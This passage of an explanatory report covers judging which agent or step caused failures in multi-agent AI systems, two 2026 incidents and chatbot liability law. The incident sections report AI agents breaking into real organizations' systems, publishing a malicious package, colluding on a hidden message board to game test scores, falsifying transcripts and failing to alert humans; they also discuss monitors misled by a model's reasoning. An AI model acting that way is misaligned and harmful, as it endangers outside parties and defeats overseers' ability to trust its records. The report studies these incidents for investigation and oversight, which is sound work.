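Suppose the headphones order has a 90% chance of success before step 3, and the checker catches two-thirds of wrong addresses. The chance falls to 60% after step 3 and to zero after step 7, so step 3 accounts for a third of the loss. If the checker caught only a third of wrong addresses, the chance would fall to 30% after step 3, which would then account for two-thirds of the loss. The account agent's share doubles because the checker got worse. This method is therefore a poor way to judge how well each component did its job, though it is sensible for finding where a run lost its chance of success.

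An agent often makes its decisive error several steps before the run is lost. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labeled 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point where the run became unrecoverable, and about 16 for the first visible sign of failure. The annotators did not rerun anything, so they labeled a run unrecoverable from the point after which they saw no recovery.

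Some failures have no point at which success becomes impossible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 596 failed runs on simulated airline and retail tasks. After each step, software checked whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the desired result. The answer changed from yes to no in only 66 runs. The other 530 have no step that meets the second definition, so any step a judge names in them is wrong by that definition.

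### What fuller traces change

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. Without the missing inputs, developers can't always distinguish between faults that produce the same output, as in the refund example. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When for this reason.

TraceElephant includes each model's full input, the results of its tools, and metadata describing the system's design and configuration. To measure how much this helps, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the record before giving it to GPT-4o:

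| What the judge received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% |
| Everything except the metadata | 55% | 21% |
| Everything except the inputs | 54% | 18% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% |

When the judge could look up individual steps instead of reading the whole trace at once, its step accuracy was 17% with outputs alone and 30% with everything. Chen and colleagues report this as a 76% improvement, which is the relative gain, but the judge was still wrong about 70% of the time. In these experiments, it also had the correct answer to the task or the software test results. Without them, its step accuracy fell from 30% to 26%.

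Reruns added little, raising step accuracy only to 33%. The judge proposed up to three candidate steps, and software replayed the run up to each one, corrected the input and checked the next three steps. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many failures came from the system's design, so even a good correction might not have made the run succeed.

Early errors were the hardest to find in Magentic-One, a system in which one model directs a fixed team of specialists. The judge found 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. A late error often leaves visible evidence, such as conflicting information from two websites, but a poor division of the task at the start may show up only when another agent's work fails many steps later.

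### Whether a failure has one cause

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) question whether there is a single right answer to which step went wrong. In one of their examples, two analysts blame different steps of the same run because one expects the agents to search the web before writing code, while the other accepts starting with code.

Three experienced annotators hired by In and colleagues independently examined every step of 289 failed runs. When they flagged a step as a cause of the failure, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps flagged by at least one annotator, all three flagged only 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and one flagged 56.1%.

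These figures probably overstate the disagreement about the main cause. If one annotator flags five questionable steps and another flags only the worst of them, they disagree about four steps even though they agree about the worst. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators to name one step per run. The annotators' initial agreement was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed uncertain cases until they agreed.

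Annotators can agree on a wrong label. Zhao and colleagues report agreement of 0.78 to 0.94 between two annotators, but both had reviewed a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have drawn them towards the same answers.

In and colleagues score judges on a ranked list of suspects instead of a single step. They rank the steps by how many experts flagged them, run each judge three times and rank its answers in the same way. A judge's list earns

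DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where i is a step's position on the list and gᵢ is larger the more experts flagged it. Dividing by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs, against 0.13 for random lists, and 0.79 on the shorter runs, against 0.31. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

A paper by In and colleagues concludes that scores on Who&When were low because the benchmark accepts only one answer per failure, not because the models were weak. They have a point, since a single label for the refund failure would leave out either the rewriter or the filter. But giving credit for any step that an expert flagged also makes the test easier. A high score means that the judge agrees with the experts, and nobody reran these systems to see whether correcting the flagged steps would have helped.

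### Do models hold an answer they don't give?

Zheng and colleagues studied seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model read a log, they recorded its activations at the end of each step. They then trained a probe on these activations to recognize the step that experts had labeled. At test time, they took the highest-scoring step as the probe's prediction.

On the short Who&When logs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly named the step that went wrong at most 14% of the time with any prompting method. The probe found it 48% of the time, close to Opus 5's accuracy when prompted for an answer. Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the probe's accuracy and Qwen's a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

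Zheng and colleagues also tried to close the gap using attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. They selected one group of heads that focused on the failing step in training logs and another that strongly influenced the step number the model wrote. During a test, software takes a vote across the first group to choose a step, then adds a signal for that step to the second group. The researchers call this grafting. On the short logs, the best prompts reached 11 to 24% step accuracy, and grafting reached 22 to 38%.

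The probes had an advantage in this comparison because only they were trained on labeled logs. A probe might learn what kind of message experts tend to blame even if the model hasn't identified why the run failed. In the introspection experiments by Rubin and colleagues, a probe beat chance even on a network with random weights. Zheng and colleagues don't report a similar control, so the gap's name implies more than their experiment can support.

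Duan and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this doubt, because their attribution program contains no language model at all. RecordRoute represents each step by its words, word pairs and short strings of letters, giving more weight to rare ones. In training, it compares the labeled step with every other step of the same run and learns weights w that give the labeled step a higher score

ρᵢ = w · φᵢ

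where φᵢ is the list of features for step i. It then names the step with the highest score, in about nine milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

*CatchBench* (2026), another benchmark, includes 126 Who&When logs that average about nine steps. RecordRoute identified the right step in 37% of them, while the probes scored between 37 and 48% on Zheng and colleagues' short logs. The comparison is rough because the two tests divided the logs differently. Still, patterns in the wording could account for much of the probes' success.

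### Planted errors

On *Who&When Pro*, RecordRoute named the right step 91% of the time. On the natural failures in TraceElephant, it managed 27%.

The planted errors have an advantage over expert labels because there is evidence that they changed the outcome. In the procedure *ReCast* (2026) describes, researchers insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. But this procedure can leave clues that natural errors lack. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words and numbers, RecordRoute still scored 87%, so its accuracy depended little on what the agents were discussing. A rule that always picks the last step scores 49% on these logs and 2% on TraceElephant. RecordRoute also scored 49% when it was tested on systems that were not in its training data.

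*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found an even clearer shortcut in the ALFAgent benchmark: judges could predict the label from where the agent's written reasoning stopped. Small judge models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers added relevant reasoning after the stopping point, the small judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

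Artificial errors can still be useful for training. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on replayed runs and runs with inserted errors. On Who&When, which contains natural failures, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%. But developers should test a judge on failures from their own system before relying on its score on inserted errors.

### Following the information backwards

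Causal-graph methods try to avoid such shortcuts by turning the log into a graph, with an arrow from each step to the later steps that used its output. They then work backwards from the wrong result. In the headphones order, the search would go from the misdirected parcel to the label and then to the account agent, and it could skip the agent that chose the box.

Following the arrows works well when wrong information passes from step to step, but less well when information never arrives. The refund assistant's search never received the word "refurbished", so there is no arrow to follow, and a judge has to compare the original question with the shortened one. An arrow also shows only that one step could have influenced another, and finding out whether it did requires a repair test.

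Published results for these methods are hard to check. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce four attribution techniques, including a graph-based one called GraphTracer, and could not match the published figures. None of the four had released code that the team could run. Duan and colleagues tested three simpler rankers that used the structure of a run but not its text. The best scored 8.7% on TraceElephant, the same as random guessing. A method that combines text and structure might do much better.

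### Filters and routers that never appear

A "full" trace in TraceElephant covers only part of a compound system. Its recorder sits between the agents and the language model, logs every request and response, and adds tool results where it can observe them. An output filter written in ordinary code could run after the last response without being logged. For the refund failure, such a trace would end with an answer containing the warning about refurbished goods, so a judge might reasonably conclude that the assistant had warned the customer.

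The recorder would also miss a router that chose the model before the first request, and a steering vector that the provider added to the model's activations. A developer can log a router, but only the provider can log the vector.

Researchers can exclude such failures from a benchmark before anyone labels them. Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of problems with the infrastructure or harness. That makes sense in a study of how agents behave, but it means their data can't show whether a judge would recognize a fault in the harness.

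*Who&When* asks for the responsible agent, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to blame. If nobody checks the test equipment first, a measurement error can be recorded as a failure of the model.

*Verifying the Verifiers* widened the choice by asking judges whether the agent or the programming task itself was at fault. The best judge used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code and tests in an isolated environment. It agreed with human labels at 0.83, compared with 0.93 among the human annotators. Weaker models too often blamed the task and produced plausible defenses of the agent. Judges can thus do well on a broad question about fault if the options include the right answer and the judges can investigate.

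### From a named step to a repair

Shen and colleagues tested whether the steps that judges blame affect the outcome. An agent based on the open model Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 programming tasks eight times each. For 47 failed runs, the researchers restored the files to their state after many of the steps and let the agent continue from there. They ran about 331 of these continuations per failed run and used the results to estimate how the chance of success changed over the run.

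Four judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then read the failed runs and named the first mistake. Of their 188 answers, 7 named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. The researchers also tested 95 of the named steps by restarting the agent just before and just after each one. At 64 of these steps, the measured chance of success did not fall.

The measurements are noisy. A modest drop is easy to miss with the minimum of 16 restarts on each side, and only 13 of the 47 runs had the planned 32 on both sides of the largest drop. The mismatch also arises partly because the judges looked for the first mistake, which may be a real mistake that the agent could easily have recovered from.

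GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, although they could have answered that there was none. A human annotator reported a mistake in 1 of 10. But the human was no better at finding the damaging step, since half of the human's ten tested labels also showed no drop.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. The two GPT-6 judges picked the same step in 52 of 57 runs, so counting the second as a separate vote would add little information. Three judges from different model families agreed in only 3 of 57.

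Shen and colleagues also calculated the effect of abandoning a failing run and starting again with its remaining steps. Restarting at the point their measurements indicated raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at a step that a judge named lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

This tests when to give up, not whether a developer can fix the named step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores judges on the fix. The judge names a step and proposes a replacement action, and software replays the run with that action. A diagnosis earns credit if the replacement works, even if the named step is not the earliest cause. As with other repair tests, the result should be compared with reruns that have no repair. *ReplayRCA* cites a dataset in which simple reruns fixed 6.9% of failures. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that their agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so simple reruns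 would have fixed many more of their failures.

A judge's answer is therefore most useful for deciding what to test first. *VERSE* (2026) reran recorded traces of coding agents and found that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that went wrong, so its own method locates steps by running code. A short list of candidate steps is also safer than a single step. On *CatchBench*, RecordRoute's first three choices included the labeled step 78% of the time, compared with 35% for random choices.

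Testing all four parts of the refund assistant one at a time took 230 reruns under the earlier assumptions. If a judge narrowed the suspects to the rewriter and the filter, the engineer would need 138, including the 46 without a repair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing the judge's proposal separately from the attribution that a person signs, so that later readers can tell them apart.

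## Two security-test incidents of July 2026: inside and outside investigations

The investigators of two incidents that came to light in July 2026 also had language models read the records, which were far too long for people to read. Both incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, which AI companies use to measure how well a model can attack computer systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from such a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations.

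Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated their own incidents, but OpenAI also let in researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### A connection that should not have existed

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that supplied the tests. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

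Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, four of them against the same organization. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

The review missed an incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for runs that might have had internet access overlooked some of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as serious. It is much better evidence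 than the first search, although Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that the filter set aside.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | The company is real but belongs to the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | It is on a simulated internet |
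| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | It is in a replica of the internet (until it recognized a real company) |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying to quit the task | The machines belong to the exercise |

### From an operational failure to biased reasoning

In July Anthropic concluded that the models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise because the prompt had ruled out internet access. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend.

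The false description had an effect. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then dismissed that concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. The research model tested its connection at length and concluded that somebody had built a sealed copy of the entire internet.

But a false statement should not mislead a careful reasoner for long. If a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, two independent observations that are each ten times as likely on the real internet lower its confidence to about 50%, and a third lowers it to about 9%. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its thirtieth action and took more than 1,800 actions after that. A model that takes seriously the idea that it is in a perfect replica can't learn this way, because a perfect replica would produce the same observations as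 the real internet. For the same reason, it can't safely rule out that it is harming someone.

On August 31, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it did not consider the incidents purely operational issues. Its full assessment soon afterwards faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, which favors whatever lets the task continue. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

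Anthropic had tested those statements in several ways. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described about 1% that way. Mythos 5 could therefore recognize evidence of real systems, but the earlier part of the run had changed how it interpreted that evidence.

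Anthropic also restarted the model from stored points in the transcript with edited evidence. In reruns from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs of a real system raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. By the standard of faithfulness, "I thought it was a simulation" is a poor explanation here, because changing what the model wrote about its situation barely changed what it did. The explanation still has some value, since Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original route for publishing the package when a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

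In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to access the company's system, but when Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that it wasn't authorized. Making the company look more real had almost no effect on its behavior, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of reruns in which it touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%. As its explanation implied, permission seems to have mattered more to its behavior than whether the company was real.

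The July report had praised the research model for stopping once it recognized a real company. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other reruns, but the original stop was at least partly luck. The results support Anthropic's July warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated runs.

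In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so this incident makes it even harder to blame the internet connection alone.

### Causes on both sides

Operational problems still explain part of what happened, and sometimes more than the July report indicated. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. It tried to give up seven more times. The research model also lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. In reruns where Anthropic gave the model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding the target gone.

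These incidents required an open connection, a task the model could not finish, and a model willing to look elsewhere. An engineer at Irregular could have prevented them by closing the connection, as could a more careful model by stopping. Anthropic thinks that isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents, but also that Claude should behave well when isolation fails.

Anthropic also looked for causes in training and found no single one. Many training environments are simulations, so the models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Mythos 5's final training also lacked some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, and the released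 Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task is solvable. They should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to misread everything it finds. However, instructions seem to lose their effect within a few turns. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A single sentence at the start of a run with 1,800 actions may therefore not be enough.

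### Six days at OpenAI

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report. METR could say whether important information was missing, and wrote that none was, except where the report notes it.

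The questions covered which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. They did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many received unintentionally impossible tasks and worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway.

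The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* repeats OpenAI's earlier explanation that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. They expected the scorer to check how they got their answers, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Like Claude, these agents acted on false beliefs about the test they were in. The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR's search found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that did.

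### Gaps in the record

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked messages at random from the message board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. They found the authors of three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and found the authors of 25%.

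This convinced OpenAI to collect a fuller set of transcripts and invite the researchers back for a third visit. With about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and most of the others to a particular agent. They estimate that the final set contains a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The test works because the messages and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. Without the messages, the researchers could not easily have told that the first selection was so incomplete. The fuller set also changed the report substantially, since most of the report's analysis dates from the last visit.

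The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small and obvious examples but could not rule out better-hidden ones. The refund assistant's filter can't alter the log of its deletions, but a capable agent that runs commands may be able to affect the records of its work. Developers can guard against this by storing traces where agents can't access them and keeping a second record elsewhere for comparison.

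### A participant reads the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If all 1,300 averaged two million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 70 years of full-time work to read them. The researchers therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, label behavior and write summaries. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could not fully check either.

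The most ordinary problem was that agents made errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent they described. In one case, an agent had disguised a harmful submission as routine work, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the submitting agent had received approval from the other agents on the message board.

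Anthropic had measured a similar effect in its own monitoring. One of its monitors, a model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Investigators can learn a great deal from a chain of thought, but it is also an argument for the model's own interpretation. Running each search with and without the reasoning would show how much it had swayed the reader.

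METR worried most that GPT-5.6 Sol might deceive the investigators. The model had taken part in the incident, cooperating with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. Reading thousands of their messages could have made it more inclined to cover for them. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have detected them.

The researchers had several ways to check its work, and these differ a good deal in what they can catch:

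- Tracing random messages is the strongest check. The model may fail to find an author, but when it does find one, a person can compare the message with the transcript. OpenAI's repeat of an earlier round also used a larger sample.
- To check the times that the analysis agents had reconstructed for the agents' actions, the researchers compared some with 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- They repeated some searches with different instructions. A general search for deception had missed the falsified records, and a later search aimed specifically at them found 96 affected transcripts. It still missed several cases that the researchers knew about.
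- They read many messages and passages themselves and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. However, the analysis agents had selected most of the passages.

Reading a passage that the model selected can expose an exaggerated claim, but it can't reveal what the model left out. Finding omissions requires reading a random sample, and even a large sample can miss rare events. If the researchers had read 100 random transcripts in full and found nothing the model had missed, then at the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 3% of the other 1,200 transcripts, or about 36, could still contain something important the model missed. METR's findings about common behavior, such as how many agents joined the attack, are therefore much more reliable than any conclusion that rare behavior, such as serious attempts to deceive people, was absent because METR didn't find it.

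A model from a different developer would have been a useful additional reader of the transcripts. It could still make mistakes but would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots, or any inclination Sol has to protect copies of itself. OpenAI could run an open-weight model on its own computers if it didn't want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

Anthropic relied on models to classify its evidence too, and could not check every label by hand. It trusts comparisons most, such as those between reruns with and without signs of a real system. A classifier that is slightly too strict will usually be too strict in both groups, so the difference between them is still informative.

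### How far each inquiry got

| Question | Anthropic's inquiry | METR and Redwood's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Were the records complete? | It missed one incident, then widened the scan | It measured the gap and obtained a fuller set |
| What did the models do? | A detailed account of three incidents, a preliminary one of the fourth | A good account of the main events, less certain for rare behavior |
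| Would they have acted differently with other information? | It tested this by rerunning the models | It could not rerun the main model |
| How did training contribute? | Some evidence, no single cause | Outside the agreed questions |
| Who controlled publication? | Anthropic | METR wrote the report, and OpenAI could redact it |

Anthropic got further in explaining its models' behavior because it could rerun them with changed evidence. METR had only transcripts of the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could therefore show that impossible tasks came before the cheating and give good reasons to link the two, but it could not give the same agents solvable tasks to see whether the attack still happened.

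Anthropic's first explanation was also the more comfortable one for a company that sells the models, because a connection left open at a partner is easier to fix than a tendency to reason badly. Anthropic corrected the explanation within weeks and published the evidence against it, including its mistake in training Mythos 5. It deserves credit for that, but readers could not have made the correction themselves because they did not have the models or most of the transcripts.

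METR depended on OpenAI in a different way. It acknowledges that wanting to maintain good relations and to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been blunter without those concerns.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic found the January incident while preparing for this investigation, before METR had examined anything.

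### Access by invitation

Before its visit to OpenAI, METR had called on AI companies to record incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. It wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR eventually got nearly complete transcripts and interviewed staff, but it did not get access to the research model or the training data.

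In the autumn both companies began to offer longer-term access. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

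OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

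The best argument for such arrangements is that they can begin before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack, so pre-release testing would not have covered it.

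Voluntary access can also be fast. METR was at OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed the attack and published its report four weeks later, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Uber crash. Staff may talk more freely to invited investigators than to officials who could punish their employer. OpenAI's researchers were forthcoming, and the company provided much more data than it had first planned.

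But the company decides how much access to give. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read its internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

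Outside investigators may also be unable to publish their evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers at least know they are being asked to trust METR's judgment.

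### The case for compulsion

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot send its regulator away.

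These objections support giving some investigators legal powers like the NTSB's. Such investigators could choose their own dates and questions, and a company could not avoid scrutiny by declining to invite them. They would also have less reason to soften a report in the hope of being invited back. This matters most in the worst incidents, when a company has the strongest reason to restrict access.

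Confidentiality is a weaker objection to compelling companies to share evidence than it may seem, because an official investigator can examine the details of a model's training without making them public. An agency could publish its conclusions, keep the sensitive evidence secret, and have someone without ties to the company decide what to withhold.

A better objection is that the agency might lack expertise. NHTSA had legal powers over GM but did not understand airbags well enough to challenge the company's explanations, and few people outside the AI companies know how to investigate hundreds of cooperating agents. Forcing companies to cooperate could also make their staff more guarded, or give the companies a reason to keep fewer records. A law would therefore have to require companies to preserve evidence, and the agency would probably have to hire or borrow people from groups like METR.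 It would still have the same difficulty reading millions of tokens with models it can't fully trust.

The two approaches can coexist. Embedded assessors are better placed to notice problems early, and an agency could take over after an attack on outsiders, when cooperation is no longer enough. Shutting down OpenAI's research model was a sensible precaution, but an agency's most useful power might have been the legal authority to order OpenAI to run the model again in a properly isolated environment, with tasks it could solve.

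## Air Canada's chatbot and European law: who must answer and what must be recorded

The law can also make a company pay for a failure that nobody has explained. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada does not grant the reduced fare after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline never agreed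 on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. (The two fares add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt apparently got slightly too little.)

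Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI. The reply could have come from an outdated script, a search that found an old page, or a language model that misread the right page.

Rivers did not have to choose between these possibilities, because a claim of negligent misrepresentation does not require knowing how the chatbot worked. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. An explanation might even have helped Air Canada, because a company that can show careful testing has some defense against negligence. When calculating damages, Rivers noted that Air Canada had submitted no evidence of what the bereavement fare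 would have been, inferred that it had none that would help its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way.

The law can therefore make someone answer for a failure even when no one can explain it. Moffatt got the money without waiting for an investigation, but the order gave Air Canada little reason to conduct one, since paying C$812 may well be cheaper than looking for the cause. The decision is also a weak precedent. Hedley (2024) calls it low-level and its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of lawyers.

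### Many hands in many companies

*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes four barriers to holding people accountable for software. One is the problem of many hands, a term the political theorist Dennis Thompson had used for governments. When many people contribute to a harmful outcome, each may have done too little to seem responsible for it. Nissenbaum's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty software, a missing hardware safeguard and a manufacturer slow to believe the hospitals' reports all contributed.

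The other barriers are treating bugs as inevitable, letting companies own software while disclaiming liability for it, and blaming the computer, as Air Canada did. Nissenbaum recommended clearer standards of care and strict liability for consumer software, under which the victim does not have to prove negligence. She also distinguished liability from accountability. An insurer that had nothing to do with a failure can compensate the victim, but accountability requires the people who contributed to the failure to answer for their part. Moffatt got compensation but very little accountability. The Uber operator's conviction shows the opposite danger, a moral crumple zone in which one person takes most of the blame.

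Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended the problem to chains of companies in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). A shop may rent a model from one company and a filter from another, and each company may depend on further suppliers. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain. Responsibility is spread along the chain, so a rule that applies only to a single company in control may not apply to any of them.

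GM's staff could at least have asked colleagues in another department about the airbags. A shop can ask its model provider only for information its contract entitles it to, and a small customer of a very large provider usually has to accept the standard contract.

### The AI Act's duties and their dates

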